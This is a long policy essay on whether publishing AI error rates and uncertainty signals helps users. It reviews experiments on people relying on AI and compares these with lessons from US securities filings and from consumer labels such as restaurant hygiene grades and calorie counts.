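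People should have stopped delegating when there were nine lemons, with or without the accuracy figures, but they still delegated a third of their decisions. Participants without disclosure overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates didn't improve significantly with experience.

Erlei and colleagues tested full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons. Disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions, equivalent to about three more right answers. Participants could pick out the one good system with certainty, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI. Over the 30 decisions, they earned an average of 147 coins less than if they had delegated everything, equivalent to about five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as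 possible reasons, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. This group had only 30 people, so the 57.7% figure is less certain than the others.

This is fairly good evidence for publishing aggregate error rates, even imperfect ones. Simple figures helped people avoid bad products without understanding how the products worked. But the experimenters supplied the figures, so no seller could choose a flattering test or obscure the result as senders did in *Complex Disclosure*. The experiment also tested only how people chose between systems.

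### Less trust or better decisions

A notice or signal can make people accept fewer wrong answers just by making them accept fewer answers overall. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

Suppose readers normally accept 90% of answers. A notice that makes readers doubt all answers equally lowers this to 70%. A more selective signal lowers acceptance to 85% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. The table gives the results per 1,000 answers.

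| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500 answers wrong** | | | |
| Nothing shown | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Even doubt | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Selective signal | 75 | 250 | 325 |
| **20 answers wrong** | | | |
| Nothing shown | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Even doubt | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Selective signal | 147 | 10 | 157 |

If half the answers are wrong, doubt spread evenly across all of them prevents as many mistakes as it causes. If only 20 of 1,000 are wrong, it prevents 4 errors but leads readers to reject 196 more right answers. The selective signal then prevents 8 errors and leads readers to reject 49 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Doubt does less harm where readers can check an answer instead of rejecting it.

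Experimenters often test displays on an AI with a high error rate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, compares uncertainty displays for single words, steps of reasoning and whole answers, using eight questions, four of which the AI got wrong. A display that does well in such a test may be a nuisance in a product that is right 98% of the time.

### Notices, doubtful phrases and highlighting

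A general notice doesn't identify which answers readers should doubt, so it can help only by making them more careful overall. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) collected 378 ratings of advice that people read under different disclaimer conditions. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5, and participants generally found the advice credible regardless of condition. They rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25, with wide variation. Although these ratings measure opinions rather than decisions, and high trust is a mistake only if the advice is bad, they give little reason to expect a general notice to help much.

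*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned 400 people to different ways of presenting AI advice, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words where the model's confidence was low, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT (the US law school entrance test) and made numerical estimates from pictures.

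*PaperTrail* (2026), summarising research on the same three measures, reports that the simple disclaimer can be effective. Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance, but they often took people more time and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This resembles the even doubt in the table.

The disclaimer may have helped because a person who doubts the answer to a logic puzzle can work through it again. Someone reading about an unfamiliar illness can't check the advice that way, so the result may not apply to medical advice. Highlighting has worked better in some other studies. For example, *PaperTrail* cites a laboratory study in which highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors.

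Statements of uncertainty can be more selective because they vary from answer to answer. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answering medical questions agreed with an AI less often, and answered more questions correctly, when it wrote "I'm not sure, but..." The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. A regulator who required "a statement of uncertainty" without testing the wording could easily end up with the weaker wording.

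A phrase expressing doubt also has to appear beside the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers could barely tell right explanations from wrong ones. In a further experiment, they matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that expressed doubt at random would lower trust without helping readers tell them apart.

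### Sources and explanations

Sources have done more than explanations to help people judge when to rely on an AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a large 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers and, according to *PaperTrail*, also supported appropriate reliance on right ones.

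Inconsistencies in wrong explanations also reduced over-reliance. But developers have an incentive to remove them, because they look like defects and make the product less pleasant to read. If the answer stays wrong, removing them takes away a clue that could help the reader notice the error. Requiring sources therefore seems more promising than requiring an explanation for each answer, as long as people open the sources.

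### Seeing the error rate

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people respond to errors they have seen for themselves. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, and then summarised the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

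The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. If the tool kept failing at the rate people had seen, the chance would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. People therefore undervalued the best version most. Their average bids fell by 6 cents from the best version to the worst, while the value fell by 20 cents.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. But such doubts would lower all three bids in proportion, so the highest bid would still have been 1.8 times the lowest if participants had taken the error rates at face value. The actual ratio was only about 1.3. Some caution was also sensible, since ten attempts are a small sample.

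Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, and the difference wasn't significant. In their bids, people took account of how many errors there were but made little use of where they occurred. This makes it less likely that users will work out from a few examples which tasks a model does well. They may need to see error rates for each type of task.

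### Numerical confidence and expert readers

A number gives readers more detail than a phrase, but they have to weigh it against their own judgement. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked them to state the probability that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an AI's estimate as a percentage. They knew the AI was better at this than the average person and worse than the best.

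The AI's estimates improved accuracy on average, but people who judged their own ability well gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose self-assessment was one standard deviation more accurate benefited 20% more from the AI. Suppose the AI estimates a 70% chance that someone is over 21, and a participant feels 90% sure that the person isn't. Whether she should change her mind depends on how often she is right when she feels 90% sure, which she can't learn from the AI's estimate.

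People with low ability who knew it gained the most from AI, but people with low ability tended to judge themselves less accurately. Caplin and colleagues calculate that if everyone assessed their own ability correctly, AI would narrow the gap between weak and strong performers nearly twice as much as it did.

These conditions favour numerical confidence, because the experimenters made sure the AI's percentages were calibrated. The comparison group saw no AI estimate, so the experiment also can't separate the value of the AI's confidence from the value of its answer.

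Even professionals can misuse such numbers. Caplin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions about chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but it didn't improve their performance on average because they combined its predictions with their own judgement incorrectly.

Erlei and colleagues add that the radiologists' decisions improved when the AI's predictions were certain, but that the radiologists failed to adjust properly when the predictions were uncertain. This is discouraging for confidence signals, because a doctor's own judgement should count most when the prediction is uncertain. Endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, did better in a study by Reverberi and colleagues, rationally combining AI advice with their own opinion. A regulator would therefore need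 to test a signal with the profession concerned, and can't assume it will work just because its readers are professionals.

### More information and more repetition

*Complex Disclosure* gives the most direct evidence of overload: the average error was about five times as large for reports of 20 numbers as for reports of one. But every number in those reports mattered, so the experiment shows that people struggle to work out a fact from many pieces. It doesn't test Persson's idea that irrelevant facts can hide an important one.

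More information helped in the AI market. With nine lemons, disclosing accuracy alone added only 8 coins per ten decisions, but disclosing data quality as well raised the gain to 91. Participants could find the good system by looking for two high ratings, while receivers in *Complex Disclosure* had to add up many numbers under a time limit. The work needed to use a disclosure may therefore matter more than the number of facts in it.

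Players in *Complex Disclosure* made better decisions with repetition, but they learned the truth after every round. A notice under a chatbot gives no such feedback. If 2% of answers are wrong, a user sees the notice beside 49 right answers for every wrong one and may never discover which one was wrong. People would probably stop paying attention to the notice, but none of these experiments tests warning fatigue directly. A direct test would show people the same notice for weeks and compare how well they catch errors at the beginning and at the end.

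### What a short online task can't show

Participants in these experiments probably read more carefully than ordinary users do. Erlei and colleagues admitted only people who had answered every question about the instructions correctly, and those participants had only the decisions to make. An office worker with 40 emails to answer may not look at an accuracy figure at all. But people might take more care over a diagnosis or a contract than participants did over a $0.50 reward.

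Many of the tasks also don't let participants check answers. Participants in the AI market had to delegate a decision or make it themselves, and couldn't look at the system's answer first. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is closer to ordinary use because it let people open links and search the web before deciding. A signal that leads people to check the answers that need checking may be valuable even if it doesn't help them judge those answers on sight.

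Low error rates are the hardest condition to reproduce. A researcher who wants to observe readers' responses to 500 wrong answers needs 25,000 answers at an error rate of 2%, compared with 1,000 at 50%. Few laboratories can afford 25,000, but a large AI provider handles far more every day. It could show different notices and signals to randomly chosen users for several months, then have reviewers check a sample of the answers those users relied on.

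## What securities disclosure has achieved

Companies that sell shares to the US public have had to publish their finances since the 1930s. That record is far longer than any experiment, and the companies have real money at stake and can afford lawyers. Unlike the laboratory studies, stock markets also have professional readers, whose decisions affect people who never read the disclosures.

### What companies must disclose

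The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company selling new shares to give buyers a prospectus that describes its business, finances and risks. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 adds regular reports, mainly the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly Form 10-Q. Companies file these with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which publishes them online. The reports must cover material information, which is roughly anything a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding how to invest or vote.

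Investors don't have to take the reports on trust. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, sets accounting rules, such as when a sale counts as revenue, so that investors can compare companies' figures. An outside auditor examines the annual accounts. The SEC can investigate and seek penalties, and shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements.

These rules already cover what companies tell investors about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites the SEC's case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people were helping with the vast majority of orders. The case protected Presto's shareholders, but securities law would not have required the company to tell restaurants which orders the system had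 got wrong.

### Whether investors gained

Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether these duties help investors. George Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from around 1950, measuring each against the overall market. He reported in 1964 that buyers had done little better under the SEC, although the gap between the best and worst issues had narrowed. Critics disputed both his data and his interpretation. A narrower gap could mean that fewer investors were badly misled, or only that risky young companies had stopped selling shares to the public.

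In 1973 George Benston studied companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange when the 1934 act passed. Many already published their sales figures. If the act had given investors valuable information, the shares of the other companies should have behaved differently once it forced them to publish theirs too. Benston found no sign that they did.

The 1934 act applied to all listed companies at once, so researchers had no good comparison group. Congress created one in 1964 by extending the duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with similar exchange-listed ones, which had been under the rules for 30 years. The shares of the most affected companies beat the comparison group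 by about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. From the law's first proposal until it took effect, they beat it by an estimated 11.5% to 22.1%.

For a company worth $100 million, a 3.5% gain is $3.5 million, net of the compliance costs investors expected. The larger estimates are less reliable because they cover a longer period, when many other things could have affected these companies. The 1964 law also introduced rules on shareholder votes and insider trading, so financial reports may not explain the whole gain. Some of what shareholders gained may also have come at the expense of insiders.

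Greenstone and colleagues suggest that disclosure made managers focus more on shareholders' interests. If so, the law worked largely by changing what managers did, and ordinary investors didn't need to understand the reports. An AI developer that had to publish its model's error rate on contracts might likewise work harder to lower it, even if few customers saw the figure.

### Longer reports that repeat themselves

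The reports themselves have got worse in several ways. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analysed 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. Between 1996 and 2013, the median length rose from 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, which takes more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute. The text also became less specific, and a growing share of it was boilerplate that could appear in almost any company's report.

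*The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, states that by 2013 the median 10-K repeated about 3,300 words verbatim from elsewhere in the same document. By a standard readability formula, a reader needed 21.6 years of formal education to follow it fully.

Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three of them accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and estimates of what assets would sell for. Each grew sharply when a new rule on it took effect. Changes in the risk of lawsuits explained little of the growth, which counts against Grossman's suggestion that fear of being sued drives companies to disclose too much. That fear may still affect how companies respond to a new rule.

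Companies wrote more even when a rule had little to do with their business, and those additions were especially generic. AI disclosures have followed a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which examines UK annual reports, describes a study by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues of more than 30,000 US filings. Mentions of AI risk grew steeply, while descriptions of what companies were doing about it stayed generic. A duty to "describe the risk of errors" would probably produce more generic disclosure.

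The SEC can't simply delete the sections with the most boilerplate, though. Of the three topics that grew, only risk factors seemed to give the market new information. Share prices and trading volumes moved with the risk factors section in the days around the filing, but not with the sections on internal controls and asset values. Dyer and colleagues also cite research finding that more specific descriptions of risk produced larger market reactions and helped analysts judge risk better.

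### Bad results and difficult prose

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, tested whether companies with bad news write less clearly. Li measured 55,719 reports by length and by the Fog index, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A report that averages 25 words a sentence and has 20% long words scores 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, the threshold for unreadable text on Li's scale.

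Companies with lower earnings filed longer reports that were harder to read, and a company's report usually became harder to read when its earnings fell. But Li calls the effect economically small. Losses may also take more explaining than profits, because they come with closures, lawsuits and write-downs. Bloomfield (2008) weighed several such explanations in a discussion of Li's paper. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* points out that researchers struggle to tell whether a report is hard to read because of its language or because the business is complicated.

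Li's second, more worrying finding was that among profitable companies, those with harder-to-read reports had profits that were less likely to last. The effect was substantial, about as large as that of accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash. Concealment is also a more plausible explanation for this finding than for the first. This year's profit is in the tables, where difficult prose can't hide it, but the reasons it may not continue are in the text. An AI developer's headline error rate would also be in a table, while the warning that it doesn't hold for scanned documents or long contracts would be in the text.

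### Changes that investors missed

Professional investors also miss warnings in company filings. On 23 February 2010, the medical company Baxter filed an annual report that mentioned its Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often as the year before. Baxter had previously written that additional charges for the pump were possible, and it now changed the wording to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". Its share price didn't react. About two months later, newspapers reported tighter rules for infusion pumps and then a recall of the Colleague, and the shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks.

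*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), which tells this story, found the same pattern across US public companies from 1995 to 2014. It compared each report with the company's previous one. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed their text least, and bet against those that changed it most, would have earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month more than the portfolio's risk explained. When only the risk-factor sections were compared, the extra return was 1.88 points a month, or over 22% a year, though that estimate is less certain.

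Prices didn't move on average when the changed reports came out. They moved later, when the bad news came out elsewhere. Investors don't seem to read the reports closely. Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that investors download the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only 28.4 times immediately after filing, although some get it from other services.

Dyer and colleagues did find a reaction to risk factors around the filing date, so the two studies differ somewhat on timing. Both can be right if investors notice that a company has written a lot about risk but not which sentences are new.

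Cohen and colleagues suggest that investors miss changes in the text of filings because it isn't printed beside the earlier version, and investors seem not to make the comparison themselves. Financial tables show earlier years' figures beside the current ones, so a fall in sales is obvious. This suggests an inexpensive rule for AI documentation. Developers would publish each version with the changes marked and print the previous model's error rates beside the new ones.

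### Writing for machines

Machines downloaded 10-Ks and 10-Qs 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016, or 78% of all downloads that year, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The article summarises research by Cao, Jiang and colleagues on how companies responded, published in 2023 as *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*.

Companies with more machine readers formatted their reports to be easier for software to process. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list of words with negative meanings in finance, and investors began using it in software that scored how negative a report was. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer of the listed words, but not fewer of the words that only an older, general dictionary classed as negative. The change was small. A typical increase in machine readership went with a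 drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words, or about 50 words in a 50,000-word report.

Developers could respond the same way to a regulator that used software to grade AI documentation, by learning which phrases earn a good grade. Users might instead ask a chatbot to read the documentation for them. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) notes that a language model can find a footnote in a 10-K within seconds, but asks whether the footnote affects the model's judgement. It also cites an experiment by Croom in which an AI assistant raised investors' confidence in their information more than it improved their judgement.

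### The SEC's effort to shorten disclosure

The SEC has tried to make disclosure easier to read. In 1998 it began requiring plain English in prospectuses, and since 2020 it has required companies whose risk factors exceed 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of Regulation S-K, which governs disclosure outside the financial statements. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he argued that the rules had grown until they buried investors in immaterial information.

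The proposals since then go well beyond removing clutter. One would let companies file reports twice a year instead of quarterly. Another would lighten the duties of companies below a certain size, and the SEC estimates that 81% of public companies would qualify (WilmerHale, 2026). In November the SEC (2026) proposed that companies detail the pay of two executives in most cases, down from five or more, and that the reporting threshold for their perks rise from $10,000 to $150,000. These changes are not yet in force. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises companies to keep following the existing pay rules while the SEC takes comments.

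The research on long reports supports cutting repetition and boilerplate, but gives much less support to publishing fewer figures or publishing them less often. Professional bodies including the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, warn that half-yearly filings would widen information gaps (Almazora 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The SEC also wants to drop the separate annual report to shareholders because it duplicates the 10-K, although the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* says the shareholder report is usually easier to read.

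Half-yearly filing would at least test unraveling. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, noted that companies would still decide for themselves how often to announce earnings. If investors treat silence as bad news, most companies should keep announcing earnings every quarter.

### How professional readers protect everyone else

Securities disclosure can help people who never read it. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10, and page 140 of its annual report reveals a problem that makes them worth only $8. A fund that reads page 140 can profit by selling, and funds keep selling until the price is about $8. A retired teacher who buys the next morning doesn't overpay, even though she still doesn't know about the problem.

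A few readers are enough if they have plenty of money to trade with. They read because they profit from what they find. Their reading also protects the teacher, because she buys the same shares at the same price. When they miss page 140, as they did with Baxter, she overpays along with everyone else.

The market for AI has no equivalent price. A subscription costs the same for someone who asks general questions as for someone who asks about contracts, where the model may be wrong ten times as often. A person who discovers this weakness can't profit by shorting the model's contract answers. They could short the developer's shares if the company is listed, but a weakness in one task may barely affect the share price.

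Corporate buyers are the closest equivalent to professional investors. A bank can test a model on its own paperwork and demand a better model or a lower price. Other customers benefit if the developer responds by improving the model for everyone, but the bank will push for better handling of bank paperwork, which won't help someone asking about a medicine. A deployer that chooses a model for its own customers protects them more directly, as long as it loses something when they make mistakes.

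Independent evaluators can cover tasks that no large buyer cares about. Artificial Analysis already ranks models partly on whether they decline to answer instead of guessing. But an evaluator can't profit by trading on its findings, so it has to sell them, find a sponsor or charge the developers it judges. Charging developers creates the same conflict of interest as in bond ratings, where issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

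Insurers have money at stake, and their premiums are the nearest thing to a price on detectability. In the earlier example, an accurate flag and $500 of checks cut error losses from $2,000 to $1,000. An insurer covering those losses could take up to $1,000 off the premium for a deployer that used the flag. The deployer would then have a reason to choose a model with a good signal, even if nobody there knew what AUROC was. The insurer would have to verify the checks, because a fully insured deployer has no other reason to pay for them. And because unnoticed mistakes never become claims, premiums would tend to be too low where errors are hardest to detect.

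None of these intermediaries can protect a user from one particular wrong answer. A ranking that leads someone to switch from a model with a 5% error rate to one with a 2% error rate spares them 30 errors in 1,000 questions, but it doesn't help them find the other 20. An investor with shares in 50 companies can tolerate some wrong prices because overpriced and underpriced shares partly cancel out, whereas 49 right doses don't make up for a patient's one wrong dose. The securities record therefore supports publishing error rates for professionals to use, but offers little guidance on confidence signals for individual answers.

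### Accounting standards for AI errors

Evaluators and insurers would need figures they could compare. One proposal is to model AI reporting standards on accounting standards, with a board to define the measures and auditors to check the reported figures. The board would have to decide what counts as an error, how to treat questions the model declines to answer, and which version and settings the developer must test. Because a model's hallucination rate can change with its settings, a standard could require developers to report the rate for the settings customers get.

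A disclosure rule could also require developers to test each new model on last year's questions as well as this year's. Suppose a developer reports that its model's error rate on contracts has fallen from 6% to 3%, but it has dropped the hardest third of the questions. Rerunning the old test on the new model would reveal the effect of dropping them. Accounting rules similarly make a company restate earlier figures when it changes certain methods.

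Dyer and colleagues found less boilerplate in companies' disclosures about asset values than in those about the other two growing topics, apparently because companies had more freedom to adjust the disclosure to its importance for their business. An AI standard could give developers similar freedom by letting them leave a task blank, instead of filling it with generic text, if they don't offer the model for it.

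A model's error rate is harder to audit than a company's accounts. Accounts mostly record past events, which an auditor can check against bank statements and invoices. An error rate is useful only as a prediction. An auditor could confirm that a model got 3% of the test questions wrong, but not that it will have the same error rate on a particular law firm's contracts. The auditor would also have to keep some questions secret, since a developer could train its model on any that were public.

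Annual audits suit a company's accounts, but a developer may replace its model several times a year, so the duty would have to apply to each major release. Audits can also be expensive. The Ever-Expanding 10-K cites an SEC estimate of about $500 million a year, across all companies, for preparing the disclosures on internal controls alone. A board could limit the expense by starting with a few tasks where errors do serious harm and experts agree on the right answers.

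For those tasks, it should define a measure of detectability as well as an error rate. The review burden is a good candidate because a buyer can convert it into staff time. An office manager can use "to keep undetected errors below 1%, expect to check 49% of outputs" more easily than an AUROC of 0.63. A deployer could then repeat the published test on a few hundred of its own documents to see how far the developer's figure applies to them.

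## What consumer labels and warnings have achieved

Investors can rely on professionals to read company reports, but shoppers, diners and patients mostly have to read disclosures themselves. Governments have given them nutrition labels, hygiene grades, hospital ratings and cancer warnings, and researchers have measured the effects of many of them. Some led companies to make safer products. Others had little effect, and one made it harder for very sick patients to find a surgeon.

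### The claim that disclosure fails

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) describes mandated disclosure as perhaps both the most used and the least successful regulatory technique in the United States. It introduces a book of the same name by Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both law professors. Lawmakers tend to require disclosure when non-experts face complicated decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that these people are the least likely to read complicated information, or to understand and use it if they do. Decades of simplifying forms have brought little progress. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosures because they appeal to every political side and companies prefer them to stricter regulation.

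Even a good disclosure form competes for people's attention with all the others they receive. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* in The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in experiments. But a borrower signing a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, often more than 100 pages, and no single agency can reduce the total. They call this the accumulation problem, and compare people's attention to a common pasture overgrazed by too many lawmakers. A laboratory test of an AI notice misses the same problem, because real users also face cookie banners, privacy policies and terms of service.

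Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon mandated disclosure without necessarily replacing it. They argue that where people need advice, intermediaries such as reviewers provide it better and don't need a mandate.

### Sellers who improve although buyers don't react

Critics accept many of the book's examples but not its general conclusion. One critic, in The Regulatory Review, objects that the book mixes disclosures the law requires with text that companies' lawyers write to protect the companies, such as Apple's long iTunes terms. A chatbot's notice that it can make mistakes is often the second kind, so its failure wouldn't prove that a well-designed legal duty must fail too. Bubb, in *TMI?*, notes that the book judges disclosure against the ideal of "full disclosure", which aims to help people make complex decisions well. A label can fall far short of that ideal and still do some good.

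A more damaging objection is that disclosure can work even if buyers ignore it. Another critic in The Regulatory Review gives several examples. When water utilities had to report contaminants to their customers, large utilities cut violations by 30% to 44%, although few customers could change supplier. Some large companies promised to cut toxic pollution by as much as 90% before filing the first reports required by a 1986 law. After Medicare, the US health programme for older people, published ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at badly rated centres, although patient numbers didn't change.

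The dialysis result is weaker than it looks. A centre can get a bad rating partly through bad luck, and its death rate would tend to fall the next year even without ratings. The water result is harder to dismiss, and it resembles the gain that Greenstone and colleagues found when disclosure rules were extended to more US companies in 1964. Managers may fix a problem because they had to measure it, or because they don't want to look bad.

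A third critic, also in The Regulatory Review, agrees that disclosure usually fails but blames the surrounding laws. To this critic, disclosure is a "fig leaf for not regulating" because it lets a company do almost anything to customers as long as it has told them. An AI law could have the same defect if it let developers give a notice about errors instead of reducing them.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

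For years the favourite example of successful disclosure was the hygiene grade card in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. By January 1998 the county was turning its existing hygiene inspections into letter grades, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display their grades.

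In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner.

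Nearly 30 places worldwide later adopted grades, and the 20% figure came up in most of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had once made an exception for restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues also believed the figure, and were planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. They found that food-poisoning admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect, so they re-examined how Jin and Leslie had detected one in Los Angeles.

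They found that a huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading just as restaurant grading began. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
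| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found about the same benefit there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. The original statistical model also used other digestive illnesses as a comparison, but wrongly assumed that outside Los Angeles these followed the same trend as food poisoning. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used a comparison group that allowed for the outbreak, they could no longer distinguish the effect of grades from zero.

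In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that admissions in Los Angeles fell compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, since restaurant chains cross county lines, but the outbreak is a much simpler explanation. Salmonella cases fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998 and by only 20% in Los Angeles, so the grades would have to have had a larger effect in Orange County than in Los Angeles itself.

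Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners noticed the cards still stands. It is still unclear whether grades prevent illness. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after New York City introduced grades in 2010, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state. But this study also compares one city with its surroundings, so an unrelated local change could produce the same pattern.

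### When nearly every restaurant gets an A

Some of the improvement in scores was suspicious even in the original data. Once an A was worth money, Los Angeles inspectors gave a large number of restaurants exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Ho (2012) found in *Fudging the Nudge* that 703 restaurants there had a score of 90 and only two had 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C, so a diner learns almost nothing from an A. The numerical scores behind the grades were more useful, since they explained about a quarter of the variation in restaurants' next scores.

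New York's grades did vary, but a restaurant's score at one inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next. Fewer than 14 penalty points earns an A, and one falafel restaurant got 59, 5, 16, 9 and 27 at successive inspections. Ho suspects that New York's inspection rules were too complicated for inspectors to apply consistently. Grading also left inspectors less time for the most dangerous restaurants, because they had to return to lower-risk ones to settle their grades.

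A test for AI could go wrong in both ways. If a law required an AUROC of 0.70, many products would probably score 0.70 or 0.71, and buyers couldn't tell which had barely passed. Publishing the scores would reduce the reward for reaching the threshold. Makofske (2020) argues in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that letter grades in Los Angeles give a stronger incentive to manipulate scores just below a threshold than numbers would. A regulator should also test each model twice, on different questions of the same kind, and shouldn't publish the score if the two results barely agree.

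Where diners see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with San Francisco and Yelp, a website where people look for restaurants. Putting hygiene scores on Yelp cut signs of intent to buy by 12% at restaurants with low scores, compared with the others. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants cut those signs by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second alert. Diners saw the alert while choosing where to eat, and most restaurants didn't have one.

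Voluntary display worked less well. Starting in 2011, restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose whether to publish their grades. According to the critic in The Regulatory Review who described the water utilities, only 57.6% of inspections led to a published grade, and 48% of the restaurants that kept theirs private had an A. Under the unraveling argument, restaurants with an A should publish, but so many didn't that diners couldn't assume an unpublished grade was a bad one.

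### Calorie counts and trans fat

Calorie labels change people's food choices only slightly, even though they are simple and appear where people choose their food. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, a 2025 review of 25 studies, found that someone who would otherwise choose a 600-calorie meal chooses one with 589 when there is a label. The reviewers were confident in this result, which came from 16 randomised studies with 9,850 people. People may also eat less of what they choose, for a total reduction of 35 calories, but the evidence for this is weaker.

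A reduction of 11 calories hardly matters for one meal, though it could add up across a population. The review doesn't measure how restaurants respond. *Mandatory Calorie Disclosure* (Zlatevska, Neumann and Dubelaar, 2018) pooled earlier studies and found that restaurants cut about 15 calories from the average menu item, which also benefits customers who never look at the numbers.

Trans fat labeling is the clearest case of a label that worked by changing what sellers did. Trans fat, which manufacturers made by partly hardening vegetable oil, raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required packaged foods to state how much trans fat they contained. Few shoppers could have used the figure well. In a 2007 American Heart Association survey, 92% of people had heard of trans fat, but only 21% could name three foods that contained it.

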